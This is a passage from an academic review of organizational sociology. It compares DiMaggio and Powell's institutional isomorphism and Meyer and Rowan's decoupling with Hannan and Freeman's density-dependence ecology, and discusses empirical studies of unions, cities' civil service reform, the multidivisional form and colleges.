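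| A-2 | More centralized supply of resources | More like the organizations it depends on | Coercive |
| A-3 | More uncertainty about how means relate to ends | More copying of organizations that seem successful | Mimetic |
| A-4 | More ambiguous goals | More copying of organizations that seem successful | Mimetic |
| A-5 | More reliance on academic credentials in hiring | More like others in its field | Normative |
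| A-6 | More participation by managers in trade and professional associations | More like others in its field | Normative |
| B-1 | More dependence of the field on one source of support, or several similar ones | More isomorphism | Coercive |
| B-2 | More dealings with state agencies | More isomorphism | Coercive |
| B-3 | Fewer visible alternative models | Faster isomorphism | Mimetic |
| B-4 | More uncertain technology or more ambiguous goals | Faster isomorphism | Mimetic |
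| B-5 | More professionalization | More isomorphism | Normative |
| B-6 | More structuration, with a settled center, periphery and status order | More isomorphism | Normative |

The hypotheses about single organizations do not always imply that the field converges. If ten hospitals belong to ten different parent organizations, A-1 predicts that each will become more like its own parent. The hospitals would become more alike only if the parents were already similar.

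B-1 cannot separate institutional isomorphism from selection, because ecologists also expect fewer forms where resources come from fewer sources, as DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged. B-4 is more distinctive. DiMaggio and Powell thought any experiments prompted by uncertainty would be brief and that copying would soon take over. New organizations, which could have been a source of variety, would imitate established ones to be taken seriously.

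Hypothesis B-6, that organizations in more structured fields are more alike, could be circular. If a researcher decides that a field is highly structured because its members resemble one another, the hypothesis cannot fail. DiMaggio and Powell suggested measuring structuration separately, through market concentration, interviews about who has influence, or network data. But they did not consider that a pressure might stop having any effect beyond a certain level.

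### Whether daily work changes too

An organization can adopt a formal structure on paper without changing how people work each day. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that this is normal wherever an organization's success depends on following institutional rules. Much of the formal structure (the chart of offices, positions and programs) reflects what they called myths, which are rules that people take for granted as proper, whether or not they work. A company may pay for econometric forecasts that nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they were careful.

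These rules often conflict with the work or with one another. A bus company has to run the required routes even when there are no passengers, and a standard medical treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. The organization could refuse to follow the rules or admit that they do not fit, but it would lose legitimacy either way. According to Meyer and Rowan, it usually resorts to decoupling, which means formally adopting a practice while daily work goes on without it.

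To keep this up, the organization has to avoid finding out too much about its own work. It leaves the work to professionals, does not inspect them closely, and collects little data on results. It also describes its goals in ways that make them hard to fail at, as when a hospital says that it treats patients rather than that it cures them. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often go along with this, because accepting credentials at face value is easier than inspecting the work. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this a fraud. People who trust one another to act in good faith often informally solve problems that the official rules would make worse.

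Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations in an industry to be similar in formal structure but potentially quite varied in practice. DiMaggio and Powell instead expected substantial internal changes to accompany the ceremonial ones, partly because organizations that actually work the same way can coordinate more easily. Suppose fifty hospitals adopt nearly identical infection-control policies. Reading the policies alone would not show who was right, because Meyer and Rowan would not be surprised to find fifty different routines on the wards, whereas DiMaggio and Powell would expect the routines to become more alike too.

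Later research has found both patterns. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a radical reform at the Swedish railways that managers expected to cause near chaos. The organization formally carried it out, but daily operations hardly changed. In Lauren Edelman's study, which they also describe, American organizations responded to equal-employment law by creating offices that were at first largely symbolic. The people hired to run them tried to do the job anyway, and practice eventually changed. This supports DiMaggio and Powell's observation that specialists hired for ceremonial reasons become advocates for their work and can shift power inside an organization.

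Organizations' reasons for adopting a practice seem to affect whether they carry it out. Studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review found more decoupling under strong coercive pressure, especially where organizations distrusted whoever was applying it. Companies that adopted long-term pay plans for their chief executives late and under institutional pressure were less likely to put them into effect. Decoupling was least likely where powerful people cared about implementation. A rule from a distant regulator may therefore make paperwork uniform but change little else, unless someone checks the work or the organization employs someone who believes in the rule.

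A practice can also change daily work and still fail to achieve its purpose. Patricia Bromley and Powell called this means-ends decoupling. A university might run a system for monitoring teaching quality exactly as planned, while knowing that it measures quality badly. This would not be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's original sense, because people do fill in the forms and hold the meetings. But two universities with the same system could still teach very differently.

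### The authors' second thoughts

The *American Journal of Sociology* rejected the 1983 article outright before the *American Sociological Review* published it. By the 2023 lecture, it had almost 68,000 citations on Google Scholar. Powell joked that the article would have been worse, or at least less cited, if he and DiMaggio had known then what they know now, because they would have tried to deal with all the complications.

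A serious complication is that the article explains how a practice becomes established but not how it goes away, although a new practice often has to displace an old one. It also does not explain what happens when the three pressures conflict, or when two professions want different things. A hospital's doctors may want to decide treatment case by case while its accountants want standard procedures. Different hospitals could settle the matter differently, so the pressures that should make them alike would make them differ. Powell also suggested two mechanisms the article omitted, which are people campaigning for a practice and people convening others and setting the agenda.

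He now thinks that asking why there are so few kinds of organization was mainly a catchy way to draw readers in. Some practices never become standard, and in some fields, such as science, change itself is a norm. Beckert (2010) attributes institutionalists' emphasis on growing similarity partly to the influence of the 1983 article, so the question may have affected what a generation of researchers looked for.

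In the lecture, Powell also reduced the theory to 75 words, and this version is more cautious than the original. Where competition is not removing poorly suited organizations, those in a well-structured field *may* become more alike if they are subject to the same formal or informal regulation, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professions are active among them. On this reading, a well-structured field need not converge if none of these conditions holds.

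According to Harrison, *The Iron Cage Redux* applies the argument to academic life. It criticizes scholarly communities for becoming like quiet suburbs, each with its own language and way of working, and Powell says that the pressure to publish before tenure has made research narrow. If these criticisms are right, scholars are becoming more alike within each specialty while the specialties become less alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a similar pattern among American radio stations, which copied local competitors, so strategies became uniform within markets but not across the country.

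## Legitimacy as a condition of survival

In his summary, Powell accepts Hannan and Freeman's ecological account of similarity where competition is fierce and survival depends on performance. He applies the three institutional pressures only elsewhere. On this view, ecological selection would explain why a town's restaurants resemble one another, while institutional pressures would explain the similarity of its public schools.

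The division depends on what counts as performance. Suppose a region has 200 clinics whose patients all do equally well. Half are accredited, and insurers pay more readily for treatment at those clinics. If 4% of the accredited clinics and 12% of the others close each year, the accredited share of the survivors rises from 50% to about 70% in ten years. This is selection, because no clinic has changed, but the unaccredited clinics closed more often because insurers did not fully accept them, not because they were worse at medicine. As Haveman and David explain, institutionalists since Meyer and Rowan have held that legitimacy helps organizations survive by bringing them resources and customers.

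It therefore helps to separate how a population becomes more alike from what its environment rewards:

| | The environment rewards good work | The environment rewards acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations fail and others replace them | Clinics with poor results close | Clinics without accreditation close |
| Organizations change | Clinics adopt a better treatment | Clinics obtain accreditation |

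Competitive selection covers the whole top row, while institutional isomorphism covers only the bottom right cell. Powell's rule distinguishes the top left cell from the bottom right. It is little help with unaccredited clinics that close, because there institutions make the population more alike without any clinic changing to comply.

### Acceptance and crowding

Ecologists have had their own theory of legitimacy since the 1980s. In *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, Hannan and Freeman (1987) argued that the founding of organizations depends on how many of the same form already exist, a number they called density. The founder of a country's first credit union has to explain to members, lenders and officials what a credit union is and why it should exist. The hundredth founder can skip most of this. Each new credit union makes the form more familiar, though the hundredth adds much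 less than the second.

Competition, by contrast, grows slowly at first and then faster. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, explains this by counting the pairs of organizations that could compete. Ten organizations make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Organizations can compete without knowing about each other, and two unions in the same federation can still draw on the same limited pool of workers.

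In its simplest form, the theory makes the founding rate proportional to

*N*^α · exp(−γ*N*²)

where *N* is the number of organizations and α and γ are positive. The first factor stands for legitimacy. If α is less than 1, it rises with *N* but more and more slowly. The second factor stands for competition and shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. Foundings peak where the two effects balance, at *N* = √(α/2γ). With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.0001, the peak is at 50 organizations.

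| Organizations | Legitimacy factor | Competition factor | Founding rate (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Ecologists expect failure rates to follow the reverse pattern, falling while the form gains acceptance and rising once it becomes crowded. The formula cannot explain where a form comes from, because it gives no foundings when *N* is zero. Hannan and Freeman therefore took the first organizations as given and studied what happened afterward.

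Legitimacy of this kind does not necessarily make a field uniform. Suppose one form has ten organizations and a newer form has one, and competition is still negligible. With α = 0.5, the older form attracts about 3.2 times as many foundings, but the newer form's share still grows because it has 9% of the organizations and gets 24% of the foundings. The older form's share would grow through foundings alone only if α were greater than 1. The older form could still come to dominate if the newer one's unfamiliarity made it fail much more often, which the theory also predicts. A researcher would therefore have to estimate how strongly acceptance affects both foundings and failures to determine whether it leads to convergence.

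### American labor unions

Hannan and Freeman tested the idea on 479 foundings of national labor unions in the United States between 1836 and 1985. They excluded unions formed by mergers or breakaways because they wanted cases in which workers had created a new national organization. After allowing for immigration, historical period and the number of recent foundings, they estimated α at 0.423 and γ at 0.000021. By these estimates, the founding rate peaked at about 100 unions, where it was roughly twice the rate at 10. The number of unions reached its maximum of 211 in 1954, when crowding had pushed the founding rate about a third below its peak.

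The number of unions leveled off about forty years before union membership began to grow rapidly, so a shortage of workers to organize is an unlikely reason for the limit. Hannan and Freeman inferred that something about the population of unions itself held the number down, but they could not explain why the limit applied nationally when many unions were in different industries and did not compete for members.

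Hannan and Freeman also found that foundings came in waves. The founding rate was highest after a year with about 15 foundings, when it was 2.3 times what it would have been after a year with none. They suggested that organizers took a burst of new unions as a sign that the time was right, but conceded that the pattern might instead reflect slow changes in conditions they had not measured. If organizers were copying one another, the pattern fits both traditions, since an ecologist would record it as selection through births and DiMaggio and Powell would see it as imitation by new organizations.

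The study also looked at competition between craft unions, which organize a single occupation, such as carpenters, and industrial unions, which organize all the production workers at a workplace. According to one estimate, the presence of 50 industrial unions cut the founding rate of craft unions by more than two thirds, whereas craft unions had no clear effect on the founding of industrial ones. It looks as if industrial unions kept new craft unions from forming. However, industrial unions had only one great surge, in the 1930s, just as federal law began to protect union organizing. When Hannan and Freeman allowed for differences between historical periods, the effect on craft unions disappeared. They preferred to explain the drop in craft union foundings by competition, but admitted that they could not settle the matter from a single surge.

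The rising part of the curve also has more than one possible explanation. Existing unions train people to run unions and put them in touch with one another, so more unions should lead to more foundings even if the public's attitude never changes. Hannan and Freeman gave this as one of their reasons for expecting the rise. Estimating α does not separate the effect of training from that of legitimacy.

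### Whether a head count can measure legitimacy

This weakness led to a long dispute, in which the critics included Lynne Zucker in 1989 and Joel Baum and Powell in 1995. As Haveman and David summarize the objection, the number of organizations is a poor guide to what anyone thinks of them. Legitimacy can come from the law, from experts' judgments of what is proper, or from familiarity, and an organization may have one of these without the others. Payday lenders, for example, are common and widely disliked. A country usually has only one central bank, yet few people question its existence. The critics wanted measures suited to each case, such as laws for or against a form, its press coverage, and its ties to the state or the professions.

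Carroll and Hannan replied to both rounds of criticism. Carroll explains that they used "legitimacy" in a narrower sense, to mean that people take a form for granted as the natural way to do something, as they do with universities and advanced education. He does not object to measuring this directly, but nobody can survey people who lived a century ago, so he thinks it sensible to infer legitimacy from a formal model in the meantime. He treats legal standing separately. Prohibition, which banned the production and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, obviously mattered to brewers, but Carroll doubts that anyone can build a general theory out of individual laws and prefers to control for them statistically.

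This is a fair answer to the complaint about definitions, but the problem of inference remains. Researchers can infer legitimacy from a model only if nothing else would produce the same curve, and there are other candidates besides training. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes (2004), in *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death*, describe Petersen and Koput's objection that density may reflect causes that researchers left out. For example, if the first organizations in a population include many weak ones that soon die, the average survivor will be sturdier. The failure rate will then fall as the population grows, even if the form is no more accepted than before.

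Hannan, Carroll and their colleagues used car makers for a cleverer test. They reasoned that ideas cross borders more easily than factories and products. A new car maker in France should therefore benefit from people's familiarity with car makers elsewhere in Europe, but compete mainly with other French firms. Carroll reports that the evidence on European producers fit this pattern. This counts against the training explanation, at least if experienced staff rarely moved abroad. But better engines also crossed borders, and they could have encouraged people to start car companies everywhere.

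The curve itself has held up fairly well. Of the 71 tests on failure rates that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes compiled, only eight significantly contradict the model. The support is weaker than this count suggests, because another dozen tests failed to support the model and some populations appear several times. American labor unions account for five of the supporting results. Defenders attribute many of the exceptions to data that begin too late to include a population's early years, when legitimacy should matter most. This explanation is reasonable, since the theory predicts that late data will miss the effect, but it also means that those studies cannot count as tests of the legitimacy half of the theory.

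A shrinking population creates a more basic difficulty. According to Carroll, the United States had almost 350 car makers around 1910 and fewer than 50 in 1945. If density measured legitimacy, and α were 0.5, the legitimacy factor would have fallen by more than 60%. But car making was still an accepted business in 1945. Carroll acknowledges that the basic model cannot explain such steep declines, and that forms do not quickly lose acceptance once they have it. Density therefore seems a plausible proxy for legitimacy only while a form is new and growing.

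Even then, researchers have to count the right organizations. Haveman and David describe studies of companies that made disk arrays, a kind of computer storage. The number of companies grew, but the form did not gain legitimacy, apparently because most of them had come from other industries and were still known mainly for their other work. The number of American brewers also grew, from 43 in 1983 to more than 400 in 1995, although beer had been familiar for centuries. Carroll argues that the newcomers were mostly microbreweries and brewpubs, which had to win acceptance as new kinds of brewery. This may be right, but researchers can make the model fit almost any data if they divide a population into new forms after seeing the numbers.

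### Childcare centers with official ties

Baum and Oliver (1991) used one of the measures the critics favored. They followed childcare organizations in Metropolitan Toronto from 1971 to 1987 and recorded which had ties to government agencies and community institutions. Those with ties were less likely to fail, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. Haveman and David note that ties to the state were especially helpful in offsetting the high failure rates of young and small organizations.

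This result fits poorly with a simple reading of Powell's rule. If institutions mattered only where competition was weak, the advantage should have shrunk as more centers competed for the same children. One could defend the rule by arguing that parents find it hard to judge a childcare center, so even intense competition for their children is not really based on performance. But the rule would then depend on whether customers and funders can tell good work from bad, rather than on how strong competition is. An industry could have plenty of competition while its members survived on reputation and official approval.

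The study does not show that acceptance alone kept the centers open. A tie to a public agency can bring money as well as respect, and better-run centers may have found ties easier to get. Baum and Oliver found that the benefit depended partly on how legitimate outsiders considered the tie, which suggests that more than money was involved, although the most respected partners may also have been the richest. The study measured survival, not similarity, but if centers without ties kept failing, the remaining centers would have become more alike, at least in having ties. Baum and Oliver warned that trying to prove one theory stronger should not keep researchers from studying how the two interact.

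### When the same pressures produce differences

In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert adds competition to DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures and argues that each of the four can make organizations more alike or more different. His examples are mostly about states, but he thinks the reasoning applies to organizations too.

Competition can push organizations to conform without eliminating any of them. Countries that want to attract mobile businesses, for example, may copy one another's tax and labor laws. Among firms, Beckert expects this pressure to be strongest where products are standardized and rivals compete mainly on cost. Where products can differ, competition may instead make firms less alike. The sociologist Harrison White described producers who watch one another closely to find a niche that nobody else occupies. Competition can have both effects at once, as when every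 country rewrites its laws to attract investors but each tries to attract a different industry.

The other mechanisms can also produce either similarity or difference. The United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War, but colonial powers deliberately gave their colonies institutions different from their own. In the nineteenth century, France, Britain and the United States faced similar problems in building railways but organized the industry differently, because each country's policymakers had their own idea of sound regulation. German lawmakers in the early twentieth century rejected a British-style estate tax as foreign, with little argument about its economic effects. The table adapts Beckert's conditions to the terms used for organizations.

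| Mechanism | Favors similarity when | Favors difference when |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | A powerful outsider wants its own model copied | The outsider prefers difference, or local defenders are strong |
| Mimetic pressure | People everywhere regard the same model as legitimate | Some reject the model as alien |
| Normative pressure | Professionals share training and networks | Professionals learned different approaches, or the model clashes with existing arrangements |
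| Competition | Products are standardized and cost decides | Firms can specialize |

Powell made a similar concession in his 2023 lecture, saying that isomorphism can lead to diversity in many unintended ways. For example, a practice that becomes established in one department can prevent another practice from spreading across the organization. If a hospital's surgeons all adopt their profession's standard record system, it may be harder for the hospital to adopt the one its regional partners use.

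Beckert relies on states, which rarely disappear, so nearly all his examples of competition are cases of change. They give no evidence of how often firms would fail before they managed to conform or specialize. He also admits that his conditions are still vague. Some, such as how standardized a product is, can be measured in advance, but others are harder to measure. If two hospitals choose different models, a researcher can always say afterward that their managers found different models attractive. The researcher would therefore need to find out what the managers thought of each model before they chose.

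## How studies of other industries tell the mechanisms apart

Researchers can rarely ask managers what they thought decades ago, but they can often reconstruct what each organization did and when. They need this detail because different processes can produce the same industry-wide totals.

### Two histories with the same totals

In the earlier example of 100 firms, A's share fell from 50% to 3.1% over twenty years because A firms failed more often than B firms. Suppose instead that no firm fails or opens, but some A firms switch to form B each year. If 8.6% of A firms (a little over four) switch in the first year, A's share falls to 45.7%, as before. The switching rate has to rise to 13.4% in year ten and 15.3% in year twenty to keep the shares on the same path.

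In the original example, no existing firm copied anything, but someone who saw only the yearly shares and assumed that firms were switching would probably conclude that they were imitating one another. The remaining A firms seem to convert faster as the number of B firms grows. The number of apparent conversions each year is roughly proportional to A's share times B's share, which is also what we would expect if A firms converted after encountering B firms.

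The firms' histories are different. In the original example, ten A firms and two or three B firms close in the first year, and twelve or thirteen new firms open. If firms switch instead, the same 100 names stay in the register for twenty years. Singh and Lumsden recommend studying the rates at which organizations open, close and change form. Measuring these rates requires records of individual organizations.

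### Dividing the change between survival and switching

With such records, a researcher can work out how much of a change came from each process. The geneticist George Price published the formula in 1970 to describe evolution in animals and plants:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is 1 for an A firm and 0 for a B firm, so its average z̄ is A's share of firms. *w* is a firm's chance of surviving the year, and w̄ is the average chance. The first term is negative if A firms survive less often than B firms. The second term measures how much the surviving firms changed.

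In the original example, the average chance of survival is 0.875. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.875 × 0.5 = −0.0375, and dividing by 0.875 gives −0.043, which accounts for the whole 4.3-point fall. If firms only switch, every firm survives, so the covariance is zero and the second term accounts for the whole fall. The last column below shows a mixture of the two cases, which gives the same total.

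| First year | Failure only | Switching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firms that fail | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| B firms that fail | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Surviving A firms that switch | 0% | 8.6% | 6% |
| Change due to survival (points) | −4.3 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Change due to switching (points) | 0 | −4.3 | −2.9 |
| Total change in A's share (points) | −4.3 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

New firms need their own term because founders can choose any form, unlike Price's animals, which inherited their features from parents. In the example, founders copied the survivors' mix of forms, so they didn't change A's share. If every founder had chosen form B instead, A's share would have dropped to 40% in one year, and new firms would account for 5.7 of the ten points. A study that followed only existing firms would then miss more than half of the change. There is less research on foundings than on failures, partly because,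 as Singh and Lumsden note, there is no organization to observe before a founding.

The equation also applies to a fall in variation. In the earlier table of five hospitals, let *z* be the squared distance between a hospital's percentage of physician board seats and the average of 50. The mean of *z* starts at 800. If hospitals A and E close, the mean falls to 267, and the survival term accounts for the whole fall. If the hospitals change instead, the mean falls to 50, and the second term accounts for the whole fall.

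However, this accounting only records how organizations changed, not why. A clinic that closed because insurers wanted accreditation counts under survival, just like one that closed because its patients did badly. A firm that switched forms to avoid bankruptcy counts under switching, although competition made it switch. To find out why organizations changed, researchers have to look at which ones changed first and which other organizations they had ties to.

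### Civil service reform

American cities are a fairly clear case of change within organizations, because cities seldom close. In the early 1900s, most of them used patronage, which let elected officials hire and fire for political reasons. Civil service rules require a city to hire on merit, often by examination, and forbid it to dismiss employees over politics.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied the spread of civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Their 1983 article reported the finding DiMaggio and Powell cited, that a city's characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption. They also compared cities whose states required reform with cities that could choose. Reform spread quickly where the state required it and gradually elsewhere. Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, note that early in the twentieth century only New York, Massachusetts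 and Ohio had such a requirement. The difference in speed is decent evidence of coercive pressure, although reformers may already have been strong in those states.

The evidence that late adopters wanted legitimacy is weaker. Tolbert and Zucker inferred this motive because city characteristics stopped predicting adoption, but those characteristics could stop predicting adoption without any change in motives. Suppose 50 large cities and 50 small ones lack civil service, and each year 10% of the remaining large cities and 2% of the remaining small ones adopt it. After twenty years, about six large cities and 33 small ones are left. Each remaining large city is still five times as likely to adopt in any given year, but we would now expect less than one adoption a year in each group, so a researcher could easily miss the difference.

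Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analyzed when 252 cities adopted merit systems between 1900 and 1940. The timing depended largely on the city's size, region, immigrant population and election rules, and on whether the state had a merit system of its own. This does not necessarily contradict Tolbert and Zucker, because a single estimate for the whole period would show that city size mattered even if it mattered a lot in 1905 and hardly at all in 1935.

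Neither study measured what city employees wanted, even though employees had the most to gain from rules against political firings. Anzia and Trounstine therefore recorded which of more than 1,000 cities had a local branch of the International Association of Fire Fighters, a union founded in 1918. By 1940, 51% of the cities with civil service had a branch, compared with 19% of those without. After they allowed for population, region and several other characteristics, cities with a branch were about 25 percentage points more likely to have civil service. When they compared cities only with others in the same state, the gap was 14 points. They also followed cities from year to year and found that a city was about 21 points more likely to have civil service once its firefighters had organized.

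Anzia and Trounstine do not treat these figures as causal estimates, because civil service may also have made it safer to form a union. But they give examples of firefighters campaigning for the reform. In 1932, firefighters in Salem, Oregon, dropped leaflets across the whole city to support a civil service ordinance.

If unions were an important cause, Tolbert and Zucker's late adopters may have been responding to pressure from their own employees rather than to a belief that a proper city has civil service. But a national union with branches in more than 400 cities could also spread one model of personnel policy among them. That looks like people campaigning for a practice, one of the mechanisms Powell later said the 1983 article had missed. To separate it from local self-interest, I would check whether the branches proposed identically worded ordinances.

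### The multidivisional form

The mechanisms are harder to tell apart among large companies, because these can fail, merge or reorganize. The multidivisional form splits a company into semi-independent divisions, each responsible for its own profits, under a headquarters that monitors them. General Motors was an early example, and this later became the usual form for large American firms.

One early approach was to look at the shape of the adoption curve. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* (1980) applied a simple model commonly used for the spread of new technologies to two groups of large industrial firms, and the model fit well. But failure or switching can produce a similar curve, as the two-form example shows, and independent problem-solving can too. Suppose a company needs divisions once it has more than a certain number of product lines, and the number of lines follows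 a bell curve across companies. If every company's number of lines grows by one standard deviation per decade, the share with divisions could follow a typical diffusion curve, going from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, without any company copying another.

*The Adoption of the M-Form Organizational Structure* (1988) applied a tougher test, which was whether the data differed from white noise, or random fluctuation without a pattern. The test could not rule out white noise, so the earlier study's good fit was not evidence of copying. Companies may still have imitated one another, since a short series of yearly counts may be too noisy to show even widespread imitation.

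Fligstein (2000), in *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, a study first published in 1985, looked at which companies adopted. It tested five theories, including Hannan and Freeman's and DiMaggio and Powell's. Companies were more likely to adopt the form in three circumstances:

- They had a strategy of selling several products, related or unrelated.
- Their president had a background in sales or finance.
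- Other firms in their industry had changed their structures.

The first result supports the historian Alfred Chandler's argument that companies reorganize to manage a wider range of products. This is close to the null explanation, in which each company solves its own problem. The second result could reflect normative pressure, if people in sales and finance had learned to regard divisions as good management, but it could also reflect their interests. A president who came up through finance may prefer a structure in which headquarters judges every division by its financial results. The third result is consistent with imitation, but firms in one industry also face the same changes in demand and technology, so they might reorganize at about the same time without paying much attention to each other.

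*Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations* (Palmer and colleagues, 1993), a study of the 1960s, could partly separate these explanations because it had data on ties between companies. It concluded that coercive and normative pressures did a lot to spread the form in that decade. *The Typical Tools for the Job* (Schneiberg and Clemens, 2006), a review of research methods in institutional theory, describes two of the results. Companies were more likely to adopt the form if they shared directors with companies indirectly tied to them that already had it, and if their chief executive had trained at a top business school. The second result supports normative pressure more directly than Fligstein's did, because it measures training. But a board that had already decided to reorganize might have hired such an executive to do it, so it would help to know whether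 the decision came before the appointment.

Copying requires some contact, even if only reading about another company. *The standardization of organizational forms as a cropping-up process* describes organizations that adopt the same form at the same time with no contact with each other and no common source. The article argues that this can happen when everyone already knows the possible forms, so that organizations invent common forms locally. If companies with no ties to earlier adopters reorganize just as early as companies with many ties, this account fits better than imitation.

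### Whom organizations copy

In 1993 Heather Haveman tested whether organizations copy successful ones. She studied California savings and loan associations that were entering new lines of business after deregulation, and counted how many large and how many profitable associations were already active in each market. Entry became more likely as the number of successful associations rose, but less likely once the market was crowded. This pattern is consistent with imitation followed by competition, and it resembles the curve that ecologists expect for foundings. However, profitable associations may have been the first to spot good markets, and the others may have found them later on their own.

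Organizations may also copy their peers. Schneiberg and Clemens describe Sarah Soule's study of American colleges and universities that sold their South Africa-related stocks. Earlier divestments most strongly influenced similar institutions, so a liberal arts college would respond more to other liberal arts colleges than to research universities. Soule interprets this as colleges watching others like themselves and copying them to protect their legitimacy. We would also expect this pattern if similar colleges had similar students, who protested at about the same time.

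For this reason, Schneiberg and Clemens would like researchers to measure directly which organizations monitor which others. If the influence of similar institutions works through monitoring, it should shrink or disappear once the analysis includes such a measure. If it stays as strong, something else that the institutions have in common is probably responsible. They note that few studies have such data.

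Another solution is to compare two practices that address the same problem. In the 1980s, many American companies feared hostile takeovers. Some adopted poison pills, which make a takeover very expensive for the buyer, and some adopted golden parachutes, which pay executives generously if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve found that poison pills spread mainly between companies with directors in common, while golden parachutes spread mainly between companies located near each other. A general fear of takeovers might explain why companies adopted both practices, but it would not explain why the practices spread differently.

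Schneiberg and Clemens point out that ties through shared directors carry information but can also reflect dependence. If a bank's director sits on a manufacturer's board and the manufacturer adopts the bank's preferred structure, the manufacturer may have learned something useful or may want to keep its loan. Similarly, personnel managers and labor lawyers promote different models of employee relations, so a company's choice could depend on which kind of specialist it hired. Researchers therefore need to know who moved where, as well as how many people moved.

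### Competition and conformity in the same data

Most of these studies look at change within organizations, so they cannot show how much similarity selection alone would have produced. In 1988, Christine Oliver used one set of voluntary social service organizations to test predictions from both traditions and from a third view, strategic choice, in which managers have enough discretion to keep their organizations different. Her results were most favorable to strategic choice. Evidence against either selection or institutional isomorphism is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

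Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac (1996) found stronger evidence against both traditions. They followed 631 private American liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986, when demand for a traditional liberal arts education was falling. Many of the colleges added professional and vocational programs, which went against the field's idea of a liberal arts college. Changes in students' preferences and in the local economy and population were good predictors of which colleges did this. The colleges generally did not copy the most prestigious ones, and they became less alike over time.

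The theory of inertia predicts that changing something as central as the curriculum should have made colleges more likely to fail, and DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts some penalty for abandoning an accepted model. But Kraatz and Zajac found no harm to enrollment or survival, and often found a benefit. As with Greve's radio stations, colleges with falling enrollment may have had little to lose by changing. The effect may also depend on whose approval mattered. A nursing program could look improper to professors of classics but sensible to students and their parents, who were paying the fees. If colleges mostly watch others like themselves, as in Soule's study, a test of whether they copied the most prestigious colleges would miss much of the imitation.

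Ecologists can test for competition more directly by checking whether organizations are hurt most by rivals that want the same customers. Haveman and David describe a study of day-care centers in Toronto that measured how far centers overlapped in the ages of the children they enrolled. A center was more likely to fail when many others took children of the same ages, and less likely when many took children of different ages. Public acceptance of day care should help a center whatever ages the other centers take, so it can't explain this difference. Competition for the same children is the obvious candidate.

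Selection can also make a population more varied. If centers fail because they are too much like their neighbors, the survivors will tend to be spread across the age groups. Haveman and David describe a related pattern in newspapers, breweries and other industries, which ecologists call resource partitioning. Large companies with broad products compete for the middle of the market, where economies of scale matter most, and many of them fail. The survivors concentrate on the middle, and small specialists do well at the edges. The large companies may become more alike while the industry as a whole becomes more varied.

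Schneiberg and Clemens review several studies that test whether official recognition helps organizations survive. In one, voluntary social service agencies were less likely to close if they were registered as charities and listed in a community directory. In another, early American car makers were more likely to survive the more races they had won. Two attempts to form a trade association had failed, and Hayagreeva Rao, who studied the races, regarded them as a kind of certification. But better cars also win more races, so quality could explain the result. Registration is a much weaker indicator of how well an agency does its work, so the result for charities is easier to interpret, although well-run agencies may also be better at completing the paperwork.

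### When the rules change

Because a new law has a date, researchers can check whether organizations changed after it passed and whether those most exposed to it changed first, as they should have if the law caused the change. Schneiberg and Clemens report that researchers studying employment law expected public agencies to feel the strongest pressure to conform, followed by nonprofits and then private firms. A technical problem that all employers shared would not usually produce this order.

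Sometimes the only evidence is a jump in the trend. Schneiberg and Clemens cite research on countries' adoption of international standards for reporting education data. The adoption rate was 10–15% per decade until the Second World War, then rose dramatically in countries with very different economies. It seems unlikely that so many discovered the same administrative need at once. But without a measure of each country's ties to international bodies, we cannot tell from the jump whether they were copying, complying or responding to the same advice. The effect of such ties can also vary between countries. In labor and welfare, for example, ratifying an international convention had a larger effect under right-wing parties and a smaller one under left-wing parties or where welfare spending was already high.

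Rules and norms can also change how organizations respond to competition. Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio studied American publishers of college textbooks and scholarly books. Until the mid-1970s, people in the industry thought of publishing mainly as an editorial profession, in which prestige and personal ties mattered most. Competition for resources then had little or no effect on whether publishers replaced their chief executives, made acquisitions or adopted the multidivisional form. After they came to see publishing as a business, competition had large effects on all three.

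Mergers can distort a count of exits among railroads too. According to Frank Dobbin and Timothy Dowd, American railroads originally managed competition through cartels and merged mainly when one railroad was failing and cheap to buy. Antitrust enforcement ended this, and the industry came to see friendly mergers, led by banks, as the proper way to avoid price wars. Each merger removed a railroad from the register, so a researcher who counted all these mergers as failures would find what looked like a wave of competitive selection, although the immediate cause was a change in policy and in accepted business practice.

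Repealing a rule should separate the mechanisms better than introducing it does, because organizations that adopted a practice only to obey the rule can then drop it. Cities very rarely gave up civil service once they had it. They may have come to take it for granted, but it also had determined defenders. When the mayor of Scranton threatened in 1926 to dismiss firefighters to make room for new hires, their union prepared to take legal action, according to Anzia and Trounstine. Researchers therefore need to know who would lose if a practice ended before they can interpret what happens after a repeal.

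### What most studies measured

In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed 26 articles that had tested DiMaggio and Powell's theory. Twenty of them measured only one of the three pressures, and for twelve of those it was mimicry. Most also measured the outcome but assumed the process behind it. For example, a researcher might see companies adopt a practice after others in their industry and call this mimicry, without checking whether a shared customer had demanded it. Researchers who don't measure coercion will tend to mistake it for imitation.

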